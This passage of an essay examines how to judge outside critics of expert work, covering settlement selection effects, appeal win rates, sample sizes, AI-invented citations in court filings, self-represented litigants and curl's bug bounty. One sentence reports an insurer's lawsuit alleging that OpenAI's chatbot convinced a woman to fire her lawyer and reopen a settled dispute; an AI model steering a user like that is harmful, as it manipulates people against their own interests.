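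A defendant with the weaker defence expects a trial to cost $80,000 (70% of $100,000, plus costs) and will settle for anything up to that. A defendant with the stronger defence expects a trial to cost $30,000. If the plaintiff demands $80,000, defendants with the weaker defence settle and the others go to trial, where the plaintiff can expect $10,000 after costs. The plaintiff averages $45,000 this way, which is better than the $30,000 from a demand that everyone would accept. As a result, every trial is against a defendant with the stronger defence.

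In this example, plaintiffs would win 20% of trials, though they would have won 45% if every dispute had gone to trial. We could have chosen a number other than 20%. Shavell concluded that the win rate at trial can take any value, whatever the rate at which plaintiffs would have won the settled cases.

Shavell had suggested that plaintiffs' win rates tend towards 50% in Priest and Klein's model because the parties' beliefs are symmetric and accurate. Gelbach (2013), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, a working paper that he revised until 2016, showed that any win rate remains possible even if both sides' beliefs follow the same distribution and become almost perfectly accurate. The few cases that reach trial are those in which at least one side is still wrong, and their outcomes depend on which side tends to be wrong. Settlement can therefore push the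 win rate away from 50% as well as towards it.

### What a win rate can still reveal

The evidence supports Priest and Klein's general point about selection better than it supports the 50% figure. Klerman and Lee's 2025 review describes a study in which experts read the files of settled and tried malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims that involved no error. If those rates applied to 100 claims of which 63 involved an error, as in the insurers' files above, only about 43% of the claims that reached trial would involve an error. Judging patients by verdicts alone would therefore understate how often they were right.

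Selection ran the other way in thirteenth-century private prosecutions. For a time, judges took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled, so Klerman could compare settled and unsettled cases. Juries found defendants guilty in 82% of the cases that had not settled and 37% of those that had. In New York City lawsuits where lawyers worked for a share of the winnings, Klerman, Lee and a colleague found little or no selection by the value of the claim. So a scorer can't apply the same correction for settlement to every kind of case.

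In most studies that simply measure how often plaintiffs win at trial, the rate isn't 50%. This doesn't cleanly refute the prediction, which is about a limit that real courts never reach. Priest and Klein thought US courts were close to that limit because only about 1% of cases went to trial and they assumed the rest settled. But judges decide many cases without a trial, and later research put the settlement rate at about two-thirds. In one large study, the win rate was near 50% in areas of law where trials were rare, and differed widely from 50% elsewhere. Siegelman and Waldfogel, in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes* (1999), tested the model on both trial rates and win rates, and found that it fitted four of six types of case.

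Researchers disagree about how much a win rate reveals when settlement selects which cases reach trial. Priest and Klein thought it revealed nothing about the law, because settlement would offset any change. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argued that settlement offsets only part of the change, so plaintiffs should win a larger share of trials if the law becomes more favourable to them. Some evidence supports this. Two researchers expected weaker employment-discrimination claims during recessions, when people who lose their jobs have more reason to sue, and found that plaintiffs did win less often then.

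Gelbach considers this too optimistic. A change in the law also changes which cases settle, and the newly tried cases may be weak enough to cancel out the direct effect. Klerman and Lee rule this out with an untestable assumption about the mix of disputes. The assumption holds if the quality of disputes is normally distributed but fails for another standard distribution that looks almost identical on a graph, so a researcher whose disputes satisfied it would have no practical way of knowing.

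On either view, a success rate by itself is a poor guide to the quality of the objections behind it. A change in one court's rate over time may be informative, if there is independent evidence that the mix of cases has stayed the same. Critics rarely have such evidence, and most report the rate itself rather than a change in it.

### Which appeals the court accepts and explains

The parties can also settle after the trial, and some higher courts can refuse to hear an appeal. In state top courts, as the last section described, defendants won about 3% of the criminal appeals they brought but 45% of those the courts agreed to hear. Even after a court decides an appeal, the outcome may be hard to find, because judges explain some decisions in a full opinion but issue only a brief order for many others, and people who search for cases tend to find the opinions.

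A tally from the federal Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, shows how selection and a small sample can imitate skill. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog looked at appeals by people without lawyers in the year to 30 September 2013. Five such appellants in civil cases received an opinion from the court, and four of them won something. Their wins included the return of a damages award, reversals of summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and the cancellation of a lower court's order.

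Five cases are too few to show that people without legal training are remarkably skilled, even though they won four of them. The exact 95% interval for their success rate runs from about 28% to 99%, so the result is consistent with winning slightly more than a quarter of the time or almost never losing.

Even the bottom of that interval is far above 10%, roughly the official reversal rate for ordinary federal appeals. If five appellants each had a 10% chance, the probability that four or more would win is

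5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

or about 0.05%, roughly one in 2,000. So the result looks very hard to put down to luck. But the calculation assumes that the five cases are a random draw from all such appeals, and they are nothing of the kind.

People without lawyers began 2,671 of the 5,137 cases filed in the Sixth Circuit that year. The court wrote opinions in 13 such appeals, or about one for every 200 filed. (The comparison is rough because some of those appeals began in earlier years.) Eight of the 13 opinions were in criminal cases, and seven of those eight appellants lost. The figure of four in five excludes the criminal cases. When they are included, five of the 13 appellants won something. In a couple of the 13 cases, a lawyer had handled part of the appeal or had also filed a brief.

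Court opinions probably overrepresent winners, because a court that overturns a ruling usually has to explain the error to the lower court, while it can reject a hopeless appeal in a few lines. Suppose 100 people without lawyers appeal and ten succeed. If the court writes opinions for seven of the ten winners and three of the 90 losers, 70% of the opinions will report a win, even though only 10% of the appeals succeeded. Five cases drawn at random from a large pool of opinions with that same share of wins would include four or more wins about 53% of the time.

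The same result can therefore have a probability of 0.05% or 53%, depending on how the cases were selected. The small figure is good evidence that these five weren't a random sample of appeals with a 10% chance of success. It doesn't show that the appellants were skilled, because the way the court chooses which decisions to explain could produce the result on its own. The blog also counted any moderate victory as a success, while the official figures don't count partial reversals.

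### Which successes the critic reports

The last filter is the critic's own choice of which attempts to mention. Someone who challenges 20 rulings at random in a court that reverses 10% of them has an 88% chance of at least one success. If the bookkeeper from the driveway case had read 20 files and told her friends only about the one that went her way, she would have told the truth, but her friends couldn't tell how good she was.

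The same thing happens across a group of critics, even if every one of them is honest. Suppose 50 people with no skill each attack five rulings in a court with a 10% reversal rate. The chance that a particular person scores three or more is about 0.86%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0086)⁵⁰ ≈ 35%

That person has a 60% success rate in a court where 10% is normal, and is far more likely than the other 49 to write about the results. The right comparison is with the 35% chance that at least one of the 50 would do this well by luck, but readers can't make it unless they know how many others tried. A reader who hears only from the winner would naturally use the 0.86% chance for a single person instead.

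Testing the winner on five new rulings would settle most of the doubt. If the winner has no skill, the chance of scoring three or more again is still 0.86%, because the winner was picked before the new results were known.

### How many cases it takes

A small sample can also hide skill. If 20% of a critic's objections are followed by reversal, twice the base rate, about a third of samples of five objections will include no successes.

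Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 10% base rate takes about 86 independent cases. This figure assumes the usual 5% risk of declaring a difference, in either direction, when the critic performs at chance, and the usual 80% chance of detecting a critic whose true success rate is 20%. Over 86 cases, an unskilled critic would average eight or nine successes, and one with a 20% success rate about 17.

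The figure of 86 applies only if the base rate is already known. If researchers have to estimate it by running a comparison group alongside the critics, they need about 199 cases in each group. Detecting a smaller advantage takes many more cases.

Objections to the same brief aren't independent, because they concern one lawyer's work and come from one critic's reading of it. Four of the bookkeeper's five objections may fail together because she misunderstood which state's law applies, or several may be right because the lawyer was careless. If the scorer uses the court's decision as the measure, all five will be marked right or all five wrong, so 85 objections, five to each of 17 briefs, would provide only 17 observations.

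Statisticians can allow for this if they know the correlation *r* between results within a brief. With *m* objections per brief, the number of objections required is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With five objections per brief and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the critic would need 258 objections, spread over about 52 briefs, to match 86 independent ones.

Separate cases can also share a cause. The D.C. Circuit's 153 criminal reversals in the year to September 2025 probably came mostly from one set of pardons. If a critic had objected to all of those convictions, the reversals should count as much closer to one success than to 153.

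### A test that could detect skill

In a sound test, researchers would draw a random sample before any critic sees the work. They could, for example, list every brief that appellees filed in a particular court in a given month and pick from the list by lottery. They would keep briefs from cases that later settle or end in a one-line order. Each critic would have to respond to every assigned brief, even if only to report no error, because critics could otherwise improve their precision by skipping the difficult ones.

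The critics would then deposit their sealed objections with someone who records the date, before the court rules. For each objection, they should state where the error is and what source would prove it. An objection such as "The case cited on page 12 held the opposite" is either right or wrong, while "The argument on page 12 is weak" could fit almost any later opinion.

The researchers would count every objection, including those the critic later regrets, and report results for every critic who took part. They should also announce in advance which result matters most. That would prevent a repeat of the Sixth Circuit tally, where the impressive figure came from one subgroup.

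To measure how often the scorers accept false objections, the researchers would mix in sham critiques that match the real ones in length, tone and apparent confidence but contain only objections they have checked are false. Suppose the expert scorers accept 30% of the sham objections and 35% of a critic's. If they also accept 90% of true objections, only about 8% of the critic's objections are true. Without the shams, the critic would seem to be right about a third of the time.

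The experts who score the objections should not know who wrote them or how the appeal ended. An expert who knows that the court reversed may look harder for merit in an objection to the winning side's earlier arguments, or read a vague complaint as a reference to the court's actual reason. Two or three experts should score each objection independently, as the students did in the default-judgment audit, and the researchers should publish how often the experts agreed. It would help to score both whether each objection is correct and whether the alleged error could have affected the outcome.

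This would give the critics' precision. To measure recall, experts would also have to search a random selection of the briefs for errors, including briefs to which no critic objected. That would take a long time. The audit's student reviewers needed 14 minutes for each debt-collection file of about 55 pages, even with a checklist of seven requirements, and an appellate brief has no such checklist. Once all the scores are final, the researchers could unseal the court's decisions and check whether the objections that the experts had accepted also appeared among the court's reasons.

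## What people without legal training find in legal work

No one appears to have published a test of whether people without legal training can find real errors in legal work. The nearest evidence comes from court records. Since 2023, courts have issued more than 2,000 decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material, mostly fake citations that anyone could have checked. They have also decided many thousands of appeals by people without lawyers, who had to find the trial judge's errors themselves.

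### What it takes to see an error

Anyone with access to the sources can see some of the errors in a brief, but a reader who doesn't know the law will miss the errors that involve no false statement.

| Error in the brief | What a critic needs to see it |
|---|---|
| A cited case does not exist | A complete database of cases |
| A quotation is inexact, or a page reference is wrong | The text of the source |
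| Dates or sums do not agree | The trial record |
| A case does not support the claim that cites it | Careful reading, and usually some idea of how court opinions work |
| A precedent is distinguishable (its facts differ in a way that matters legally) | Knowledge of which facts the legal rule depends on |
| The party gave up an argument by staying silent at trial | The trial record, and the rules on when to raise a point |
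| The brief treats a harmless error as a serious one | Judgement about how the trial would have gone without it |
| The brief ignores an important ruling for the other side | Knowledge of cases that the brief never mentions |

Suppose the firm in the driveway case cites a ruling that a neighbour gained the right to use a path by using it openly for 20 years. The bookkeeper finds the ruling, checks the quotation and is satisfied. A property lawyer would also check whether each owner had given permission, because use with permission doesn't normally create such a right. If the driveway's owner gave permission and the path's owner didn't, the precedent is distinguishable and gives the firm's client little support.

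Some of a bookkeeper's objections to a law firm's work take more legal training to settle than others. She can check a mismatched date by opening the transcript. She can also prove that the firm left out the second half of a quotation, but whether the omission misleads depends on the legal meaning of the missing words. To show that the firm misdescribed a past case, she has to distinguish the reasoning that decided the case from the court's passing remarks. If a conclusion doesn't seem to follow, the argument may have a real gap, or the firm may have skipped a step that every lawyer knows.

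Checking her remaining objection, about the deadline, takes more than counting days. In US federal courts, a filing period that would end on a Saturday, Sunday or legal holiday runs to the next working day. Someone who counts the days correctly but doesn't know this rule can therefore wrongly accuse a lawyer of filing late.

A critic who can't find a cited case has good reason to ask about it, but the case may still be real. In *Bottom-Rung Appeals*, McAlister studied the rulings that the regional federal appeals courts issued over six months and found that more than 5,000 reasoned decisions were missing from a commercial legal database. Thousands of decisions a year also never appear on free court websites.

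Software can do some of this checking. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, the head of Judicata, a legal research company, ran its brief-checking tool on two large firms' briefs in one California Supreme Court case. The tool flagged misquotations, a case that California's rules barred the lawyers from citing, and a failure to address unfavourable precedent that the court later relied on. The losing firm had made most of the errors. But the company was promoting its product, and in a single case the loser would have the worse brief half the time by chance.

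If the sorting in the table is right, untrained critics should be most accurate about the errors near the top and miss most of those near the bottom. But many errors near the top are trivial. For example, a court will rarely change its mind because a brief cites page 421 for a quotation from page 412.

### Who catches an invented citation

Invented citations are a good test of the simplest checking, because there is little room to argue about whether a case exists.

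On 9 April 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI hallucinations in a New York bankruptcy court, on behalf of the liquidators of the Prince group of companies. The firm required its lawyers to check everything an AI tool gave them and had a separate process for reviewing citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the apology that senior partner Andrew Dietderich sent the judge. He wrote that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that the citation review had missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had found them. The year before, opposing counsel had tabulated Boies Schiller Flexner's own AI errors.

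Boies Schiller told the court that Sullivan & Cromwell's motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek. Sullivan & Cromwell then listed dozens of corrections. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that many of them fixed wrong page references or misdescribed rulings, while others replaced or removed authorities that an AI tool had apparently invented. Apart from the misdescribed rulings, a patient reader with the sources could have found these errors without knowing any bankruptcy law. When the firm rechecked its other filings in the case, it found more small errors, which it did not attribute to AI.

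A Georgia trial judge relied on two fictitious cases in refusing to reopen Nimat Shahid's divorce. Shahid had argued that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the suit by publication instead of delivering the papers to her. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited the fictitious cases in reply and apparently drafted the judge's order.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia vacated the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised Lynch. It also listed 11 of the 15 case citations in her appeal brief as faulty. According to Freed (2025), a lawyer who wrote about the case, the problem came to light during the appeal. Unusually, someone with no legal training could have proved the error behind this reversal by searching for two case names. But Shahid had a lawyer on appeal, so the case is not an example of a layperson catching an expert.

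Judges catch some fake citations themselves. Boden's *Judges are identifying suspected AI hallucinations in Pa. court cases* describes a hearing in December 2025 at which Matthew Wolf, an appeals judge in Pennsylvania, interrupted a veteran lawyer and went through the citation errors in his side's brief one by one. They included a quotation that does not appear in the cited ruling. Wolf said he had spent significant time on the brief and had asked other people to double-check his work before raising the errors. The lawyer later told reporters that nobody had used AI to draft the brief.

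Lawyers also find errors in judges' orders. Butterick's *Layers of lawyers and liars* describes a New Jersey case in which defence lawyers wrote to a federal judge about an invented citation, invented quotations and misstated rulings in the judge's order. The court withdrew the order.

A lawyer or judge spotted the error in all of these cases where the person who found it is known. That may partly reflect what the legal press finds interesting. A tenant who catches a fake citation by her landlord's lawyer will get less coverage than a famous firm that catches one by another famous firm.

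### What the record of fake citations leaves out

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known record of these cases. On 12 October 2026, his database listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal-data company. People without lawyers were responsible in 885 of the US cases and lawyers in 587. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reported a similar split in early June, about 60% to 40%, when the US total was 1,058. The 587 cases attributed to lawyers are more than double the 239 that the Fifth Circuit cited in February, but the two counts may be based on different definitions.

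Most of the entries involve errors that anyone could check. Of 50 entries for decisions dated 31 March to 8 April 2026, 45 included an invented source or a false quotation. Charlotin recorded a misrepresented source in 23 of the 50, but it was the only problem in just four. This may be because AI tools seldom misrepresent a source without also inventing something, or because nobody notices subtle misrepresentations unless an obvious fake prompts a closer look. The list can't rule out the second explanation, which is more worrying.

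With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a filing only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It omits fakes that nobody noticed and most false accusations, so it can't be used to measure recall or precision.

The database also can't show whether laypeople file more documents with fake citations than lawyers do. Suppose each group filed 1,000 such documents, and opponents and judges caught 60% of the laypeople's and 40% of the lawyers'. The database would then show the same 60–40 split it shows now, even though both groups had filed the same number.

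Charlotin's table has no column for who noticed each problem, although notes on a few entries include this. In *Staley v. City of Elba*, the defendants pointed out that the plaintiff had cited non-existent cases. In *Ford v. Sherwin-Williams*, the judge noticed that a citation didn't match the case it named. Both plaintiffs were representing themselves. Researchers can't use the database to count how often the reverse happens and a person without a lawyer catches a lawyer's fake citation.

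The cases show that highly trained people skip checks they are able to make. An outsider, especially an opponent with a reason to look, could therefore find errors just by opening every source. But outsiders can skip these checks too. The 885 US filings by people without lawyers contained errors that many of them could have found with the same simple search.

### How appeals without a lawyer fare

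To win an appeal, a person without a lawyer usually needs an objection from the lower half of the table. In the year to 30 September 2025, people without lawyers filed 20,878 of the 41,824 appeals in the regional federal appeals courts, or about half, according to U.S. Courts. Prisoners' petitions made up 7,392 of them.

The federal reversal rates given earlier do not separate appellants with lawyers from those without, but Australian figures allow a direct comparison. In the High Court of Australia, the country's top court, people without lawyers succeeded 1.5% of the time between 1992–93 and 2005–06 and people with lawyers 27.7%, according to a 2018 report quoted on Law Stack Exchange (2022), a question-and-answer site. The quotation calls these cases appeals, but they are more likely to be applications for special leave, the permission that almost every appeal to that court requires. In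 2004–05 alone, 570 of the 1,054 applicants who filed had no lawyer, according to the High Court of Australia's *Question No. 173* (2007), an answer to a Senate committee.

Stewart and Stuhmcke (2019), in *Litigants and Legal Representatives*, examined all 783 special leave applications that the High Court decided between March 2013 and February 2015. None of the 358 people who represented themselves succeeded.

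| Type of case | Self-represented: granted | Other applicants: granted | Other applicants: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil, except immigration | 0 of 176 | 53 of 278 | 19% |
| Criminal | 0 of 42 | 23 of 119 | 19% |
| Immigration | 0 of 140 | 4 of 28 | 14% |
| All | 0 of 358 | 80 of 425 | 19% |

People without lawyers had no successes in 358 attempts, which gives an exact 95% interval of zero to about 1% for their success rate. The gap also appears within each type of case, so it isn't just because people without lawyers bring more immigration cases, which seldom succeed. The comparison group is unusually strong, though, because it includes governments and public authorities, which won 53.57% of their applications.

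The zero doesn't measure how often these people were right about the law. When deciding whether to hear a case, the High Court considers whether it raises a legal question of public importance, whether courts disagree about the answer, and whether the interests of justice call for a hearing. The court can therefore refuse an applicant who has correctly identified an error in the ruling below, because the error affects nobody else.

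An ordinary appeals court is a better guide because its main job is to correct errors. According to the report quoted on Law Stack Exchange, people without lawyers succeeded in 4.9% of civil appeals and 18.9% of criminal appeals in the Supreme Court of Queensland. The criminal figure is higher than the 14.9% success rate in first appeals from US state felony convictions, where most defendants probably had lawyers. The two court systems are too different for a close comparison, but these numbers give little support to the claim that people without lawyers almost never have a valid objection.

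### When law students choose the appeal

Law school clinics, in which students represent real clients under a qualified lawyer's supervision, do far better. Wang's *Are Appellate Clinics Effective?* covers nearly 300 federal appeals handled by 15 clinics. The clinics won reversals in 55% of their immigration cases, compared with 6% of all federal immigration appeals. In civil rights cases brought by prisoners, they won reversals in 41% of cases according to the article's abstract and 37% according to its introduction, compared with about 5% overall. The clinics won a full or partial reversal, or another favourable result, in about 70% of cases in each group.

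Wang directs a clinic and founded the network that supplied the data. But he searched court records to make sure the collection included every brief each clinic had filed, so the clinics could not leave out their defeats.

They could choose their cases, however. A clinic handles few appeals at a time and generally looks for ones with a serious legal question that students can work on. Some appeals courts also appoint clinics as volunteer counsel when an initial review suggests that an unrepresented person's case deserves full argument, so these cases have been screened for merit before the students see them.

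For selection alone to raise the success rate of immigration appeals from 6% to 55%, the clinics would have to be about 19 times as likely to take a winning appeal as a losing one. Two rounds of selection could produce that ratio. If the court's review multiplied the odds of success by five and the clinic's own choice by four, the combined ratio would be 20, provided that the two reviews relied on different information. The clinics' advocacy probably contributed too, but Wang's figures can't separate its effect from that of case selection. He acknowledges that the results do not come from a randomised trial, which he argues would be neither feasible nor desirable for clinics.

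Since experienced lawyers supervise the students, the study provides little evidence about what untrained critics can find. It does suggest that some people who start an appeal alone have a sound objection, because clinics take over such appeals and often win them.

### Weaker cases, weaker objections or less attention

People without lawyers may lose more often because their cases are weaker, because they argue good cases badly, or because courts pay less attention to what they write.

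Lawyers have reason to turn down hopeless cases, particularly if they are paid only when they win, and the people they reject can still appeal on their own. Suppose 100 people want to appeal. Twenty have strong cases with a 50% chance of success, and 80 have weak cases with a 5% chance. Lawyers take 16 of the strong cases and 14 of the weak ones. Even if the lawyers don't improve anyone's chances, their clients will win 29% of the time and everyone else about 8%.

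Offering legal help by lottery removes selection effects, because the cases in the two groups are equally strong on average. Greiner and Pattanayak ran such a lottery with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, whose law students represent people with low incomes. According to Wang's summary of the trial, a random offer of help had no statistically significant effect on whether people won their claims for unemployment benefits, but it did delay their cases. If such claimants lost mainly because they lacked legal help, the offer should have clearly improved their chances of winning.

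The trial measured the effect of offering legal help, though, and some people may decline the offer or find a lawyer elsewhere. A result that isn't statistically significant also doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Wang describes a separate, non-randomised study by Shanahan and colleagues, in which workers seeking benefits won 82% of the time with an experienced lawyer and 78% with a clinic student. That difference was small enough to be due to chance.

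Neither finding transfers easily to an appeals court. A benefits hearing is fairly informal, and the official in charge can ask the questions a lawyer would have asked. An appeal is usually adversarial and procedurally complex, and the 2018 Australian report cites Sandefur's review of US studies, which found that lawyers tend to help most under those conditions.

There is less evidence on whether people without lawyers raise weaker objections. In the only self-represented application in Stewart and Stuhmcke's study that the High Court heard in person, one judge told the applicant that "you are straying off into general principles" and asked which of his grounds he was addressing. He may well have had a real grievance, but he had trouble turning it into a specific objection. One hearing can't show how common this is, and the same difficulty would be invisible in the 357 applications that the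 court decided on paper.

In *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts*, Levy tested whether practical help improves results for people without lawyers. Many US trial courts have introduced reforms for these litigants, such as access to electronic filing, permission to discuss their cases with law clerks, and information about where to find assistance. Levy compared the outcomes of similar unrepresented litigants in courts with and without these reforms. He also compared the Eastern District of New York with neighbouring districts before and after it overhauled its treatment of unrepresented litigants. The reforms did not change how often these litigants won in either comparison.

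Levy's results count against the idea that people with good cases mostly lose because they can't handle the paperwork. They don't show that these people's objections are as good as a lawyer's, because a filing system doesn't help anyone work out which precedent is distinguishable. The results would also make sense if most of the cases were weak to begin with. Levy points out that the reforms may still have made the process more humane and easier to understand.

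The evidence on attention is stronger. McAlister compared more than 11,000 appeals court decisions and found that appellants without lawyers received decisions about half as long as those given to appellants with lawyers. The comparison controlled for who won, whether the court published the decision and whether it heard oral argument. The gap was even wider between some circuits. Appellants without lawyers in one circuit received decisions that were, on average, less than a tenth as long as those given to similar appellants with lawyers in another.

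Staff lawyers often draft the decisions in routine appeals, and judges then sign them. McAlister quotes one judge as saying that the urge to rubber-stamp these drafts may be "great". Judge Richard Posner resigned from the Seventh Circuit in 2017 partly because he thought the court treated people without lawyers unfairly, as Levy recounts.

A short decision can be correct, since an appeal with no arguable point needs only a few sentences. McAlister's comparison did not control for the quality of the arguments. But courts decide which appeals get oral argument and a published opinion. Because the study compared only appeals that received the same treatment, it may understate how much less attention people without lawyers receive overall.

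We can't tell from these studies how much each of the three causes contributes to the gap. Case selection probably explains much of it, given lawyers' strong incentives to choose winners and the result of the Harvard lottery. But an untrained appellant's sound objection may also lose because it is badly expressed or nobody reads it closely, and both problems would make laypeople look less accurate than they are. A court could find out more by choosing unrepresented appeals at random, appointing lawyers for them and giving them full argument. If these appeals succeeded no more often than other unrepresented appeals, weak cases would be the likely explanation.

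### Litigants who use AI

AI systems make it much easier to write an objection that looks professional. A person who has never heard of harmless error can ask a chatbot for several paragraphs about it, with citations. This removes one sign judges might have used to recognise a weak filing, and it adds invented sources that somebody else has to check.

More people may be going to court alone as a result, although the evidence is mixed. Before these tools became common, Gough and Taylor Poppe's *Unchanging Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* found no dramatic rise in self-representation in US federal trial courts since 1999. The Federal Court of Australia's *Litigants in Person and the Administration of Justice* reported that, excluding appeals to the full court, cases assigned to its judges in which the person suing or appealing had no lawyer rose from 247 in 2024 to 405 in 2025.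 In employment and industrial relations, they tripled from 19 to 57.

The number of US appeals filed by people without lawyers fell from 23,546 in the 2020 fiscal year to 20,878 in 2025, according to U.S. Courts. Within that total, civil appeals by people other than prisoners rose by 46%, from 4,599 to 6,693. This group has the easiest access to chatbots, but the figures don't show why its appeals increased, and some of the increase may have come before chatbots were widely available.

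Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 people in the US whom courts had ordered to pay money after they used AI to litigate without a lawyer. The largest award was more than $66,000. Charlotin told the reporters that invented citations were often only one factor in these penalties, and that many of the people involved were also vexatious litigants, who repeatedly bring baseless cases. The article also describes a lawsuit in which an insurer claims that OpenAI's chatbot convinced a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability dispute she had already settled.

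None of these figures shows whether people who use AI find more real errors or win more often. The database of fake citations can't be used to measure this, because it leaves out every litigant who used a chatbot and then checked its work. The best evidence that AI can help a reviewer comes from the audit of default judgments, in which law students with AI assistance raised fewer false alarms. But those students could check the system's output against quotations from the file. A litigant with a chatbot gets the same protection only by opening the sources, a step Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers missed.

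## Outsiders checking software and published science

Outside critics' claims are easier to judge in software and published science than in court, because others can check the objection itself instead of inferring its merit from who won. A critic can prove a security flaw by making the program fail, or show that a paper contains an arithmetic mistake by redoing the sum in front of the editor.

### How a bug bounty works

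A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who finds a security flaw in a piece of software. The makers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, ran one from April 2019 to January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, has published unusually detailed figures on the results.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how the curl project handles reports of security flaws. The reporter explains the suspected flaw on HackerOne, a website that handles such reports for many projects. At first, only the reporter and curl's security team of seven experienced maintainers can read the report. Someone usually replies within an hour, and the team starts working out whether the claim is true and how much it matters. They read the code, question the reporter and try any short program or set of steps offered to trigger the fault, and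 most reports are rejected at this stage.

If the team accepts a report, it agrees with the reporter on the flaw's severity and they work out a fix. The team writes a public advisory and assigns a CVE number, an identifier from an international catalogue of security flaws. Once the corrected version was out, the reporter could claim a reward from an outside fund. Stenberg reports in *curl bug-bounty stats* that a low-severity flaw earned about $500, a medium one $2,500 and a high one almost $5,000.

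The software's maintainers judge the reports, so they might be tempted to reject embarrassing ones. But a working demonstration of a bug is hard to dispute, and the team published every report once it was closed, including those it rejected.

### What outsiders reported to curl

By October 2024, Stenberg had counted 477 reports. The team confirmed 73 of them (15%) as security vulnerabilities. Another 92 (19%) described real bugs that had no effect on security, 311 (65%) described no real bug, and one was still under review. In total, 35% of the reports identified a real bug.

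These figures don't measure what non-experts can do, because nobody knows who most of the reporters were. Stenberg says that most had never contacted the project before and that many used pseudonyms. The fund paid 27 people for 69 flaws, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, found 25. At the average success rate, he would have needed to send about 160 reports, a third of all the project received, so luck is unlikely to explain his record. Stenberg writes that the best finders understand the internet protocols, curl's design and its source code, and look for places where the three don't match.

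The reports then got worse. The number the project received also rose, from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, one of his weekly newsletters.

| Period | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 | 15% |
| 2025 | 181 | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

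Many of the bad reports in 2025 were "AI slop", text from a chatbot describing a flaw that didn't exist. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) put obvious slop at about 20% of that year's submissions by July. That doesn't explain the whole decline, because removing the slop raises the confirmed share only from 5% to about 6%, still far below 15%. Stenberg suspected that AI systems had also misled many of the other reporters, in ways that were harder to spot.

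AI tools produced better results that same year when more skilled people used them. In May 2025, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Stenberg complained that the project had not received one valid security report made with AI help. By October his team had worked through 809 possible problems that two outside specialists had found with the AI tools ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, or roughly 120 fixes. This 15% includes ordinary bugs, so it should be compared with the 35% of earlier reports that described a real fault. The tools raised more false alarms than those reporters had, but they found far more faults in a short time.

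### What a false report costs

A chatbot can write a false report in seconds. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four members of the security team, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. An ordinary report therefore took 1.5 to 2 hours of work in total. With 5% of reports confirmed, the team had to read 20 to find one vulnerability:

20 × 1.5 = 30 hours, or 20 × 2 = 40 hours

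If every report had taken four people three hours, the figure would be 240 hours, but that is an upper limit. Nearly all of this time was spent on reports that revealed no vulnerability, and it doesn't include writing the fix. With 15% of reports confirmed, the same effort per report would be 10 to 13 hours per vulnerability.

The gap between the two periods was probably wider than that. In 2024, Stenberg wrote that the team could usually dismiss the worst reports in a few minutes, but warned that a long, plausible but wrong report took much more time. Some members have only about three hours a week for curl, and debunking one of these reports can use up all of it. In *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, Stenberg recorded 12 HackerOne submissions in seven days, none confirmed, and felt that he had done nothing else all week. A few good reports had arrived in the same period, some by email.

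### After the money stopped

Curl's bug bounty paid out more than $100,000 and uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities before it ended on 31 January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes a notice in which the project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

At first the change seemed to work. Reports became less frequent, although some slop still arrived, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*. But the project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and some people may not have known where to send their reports. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without paying, and large numbers of reports arrived again, but this time they were good. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, said that 15–16% were confirmed and that more of the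 rest described real bugs than before. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI help.

Better AI models are a likelier cause of the improvement than bad reporters leaving when the payments stopped. The number of reports rose as their quality improved, and maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel and many other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same thing. Payment alone had not caused the trouble in 2025 either. According to HackerOne's figures, which Stenberg cites, other open-source projects that paid for reports, including Ruby and Rails, had no comparable surge.

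The team's workload grew even as the reports improved. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that the team was receiving more than one report a day. At 1.5 to 2 hours each, triage alone would take at least 550 to 730 hours a year, compared with about 130 to 170 hours for the 86 reports of 2024. Finding each flaw took less time than in 2025, but the total time had risen, and the reports were longer than the old ones.

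The new reports also show that earlier critics had missed a lot. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. Some were in code written after the bounty began, but the bounty hunters must still have found only a small share of the flaws that existed. Counting the flaws they found could not have shown how many they missed.

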